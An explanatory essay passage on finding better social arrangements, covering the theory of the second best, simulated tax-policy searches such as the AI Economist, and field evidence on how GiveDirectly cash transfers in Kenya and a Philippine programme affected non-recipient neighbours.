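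The theory of the second best applies to moral principles too, as *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues. If a society can't fully meet one principle of justice, it may do better by departing from the others as well. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that if we describe societies by the things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best society we can reach may also be the one closest to the ideal. Happiness and freedom might be good in themselves, but competition and pollution taxes are not, which is why an economy with neither could do as well as one with both. Schwarz's suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't make the best society easier to find, because we must already know how happy and free people would be in each society to know which is closest to the ideal.

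### Searching simulated societies

Some researchers use computer simulations to search for better arrangements. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built a small simulated economy called the AI Economist, whose inhabitants gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. They learn by trial and error to earn more, while a simulated government learns to set taxes that score well on equality multiplied by productivity. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a schedule based on Emmanuel Saez's formula, even though some inhabitants learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax. In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues used language models to simulate up to a hundred workers, with backgrounds drawn from American census statistics, and again found taxes that produced more total welfare than Saez's approach. Such programs can test thousands of tax rules without hurting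 anybody, including rules very different from existing ones. But a person still has to choose the objective, and a tax rule that works on a hundred simulated workers may fail on real ones, who can emigrate, hire accountants or vote the government out. The simulations also leave out most of the ways in which people affect one another, and these effects can be large.

### What happened to the neighbours

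Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker measured some of these effects in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya, a rural area in the west of the country. The money came to more than 15 per cent of the area's annual output.

A simple trial would compare households that got money with neighbours who didn't, but the result is misleading if the money also affects the neighbours. If recipients gain 10 and their neighbours gain 4, the comparison shows a gain of only 6 and misses the neighbours' gain. If the neighbours lose 4 because prices rise, the comparison shows a gain of 14. The researchers therefore randomised twice across 653 villages. They chose at random which villages would get the programme, and also which groups of villages would have two-thirds of their villages included and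 which would have one-third. By comparing the groups, they could see what happened to people who lived near a lot of new money but received none.

About a year and a half after the transfers, households that had received nothing were spending roughly 13 per cent more than similar households in areas with less new money. Local shops and other businesses earned more, and prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. The researchers estimated that each dollar transferred increased the area's total output by about $2.50, though with a wide margin of error. They explain these results by the spare capacity that many local businesses had. A shopkeeper or miller who had been waiting for customers could serve more of them at little extra cost.

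Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge helps explain why this worked without a plan. Nobody had to decide which millers should grind more maize. But his theory would not have predicted the figure of 2.5, and neither would a council's table of gains and losses, which might list only the recipients' gains.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, had long used cash transfers as a benchmark for other programmes. In November 2024 it raised its estimate of the good done by GiveDirectly's cash programme to three to four times the earlier figure. Much of the increase came from counting the benefits to people who received no money. The rest came from larger gains in spending and fewer deaths among young children. GiveWell had not changed its moral principle that a benefit counts whoever receives it. It still judged that its top charities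 did more good per dollar than cash transfers.

The result may not carry over to other places. The money in Siaya came from foreign donors, so nobody nearby had to pay for it. If the Kenyan government had raised the same sum by taxing a neighbouring county, that county's shops would have lost customers, and the gain to the country as a whole would have been smaller. Spare capacity matters too. Deon Filmer and colleagues found that a cash programme in the Philippines raised the price of fresh foods such as eggs in remote villages where many households took part. Children in families outside the programme became more likely to be stunted. Counting only the recipients would have overstated the benefits of the Philippine programme and understated those of the Kenyan one. Before either study, an economist with good reasons to expect an effect on the neighbours could not have been sure whether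 it would help or harm them.
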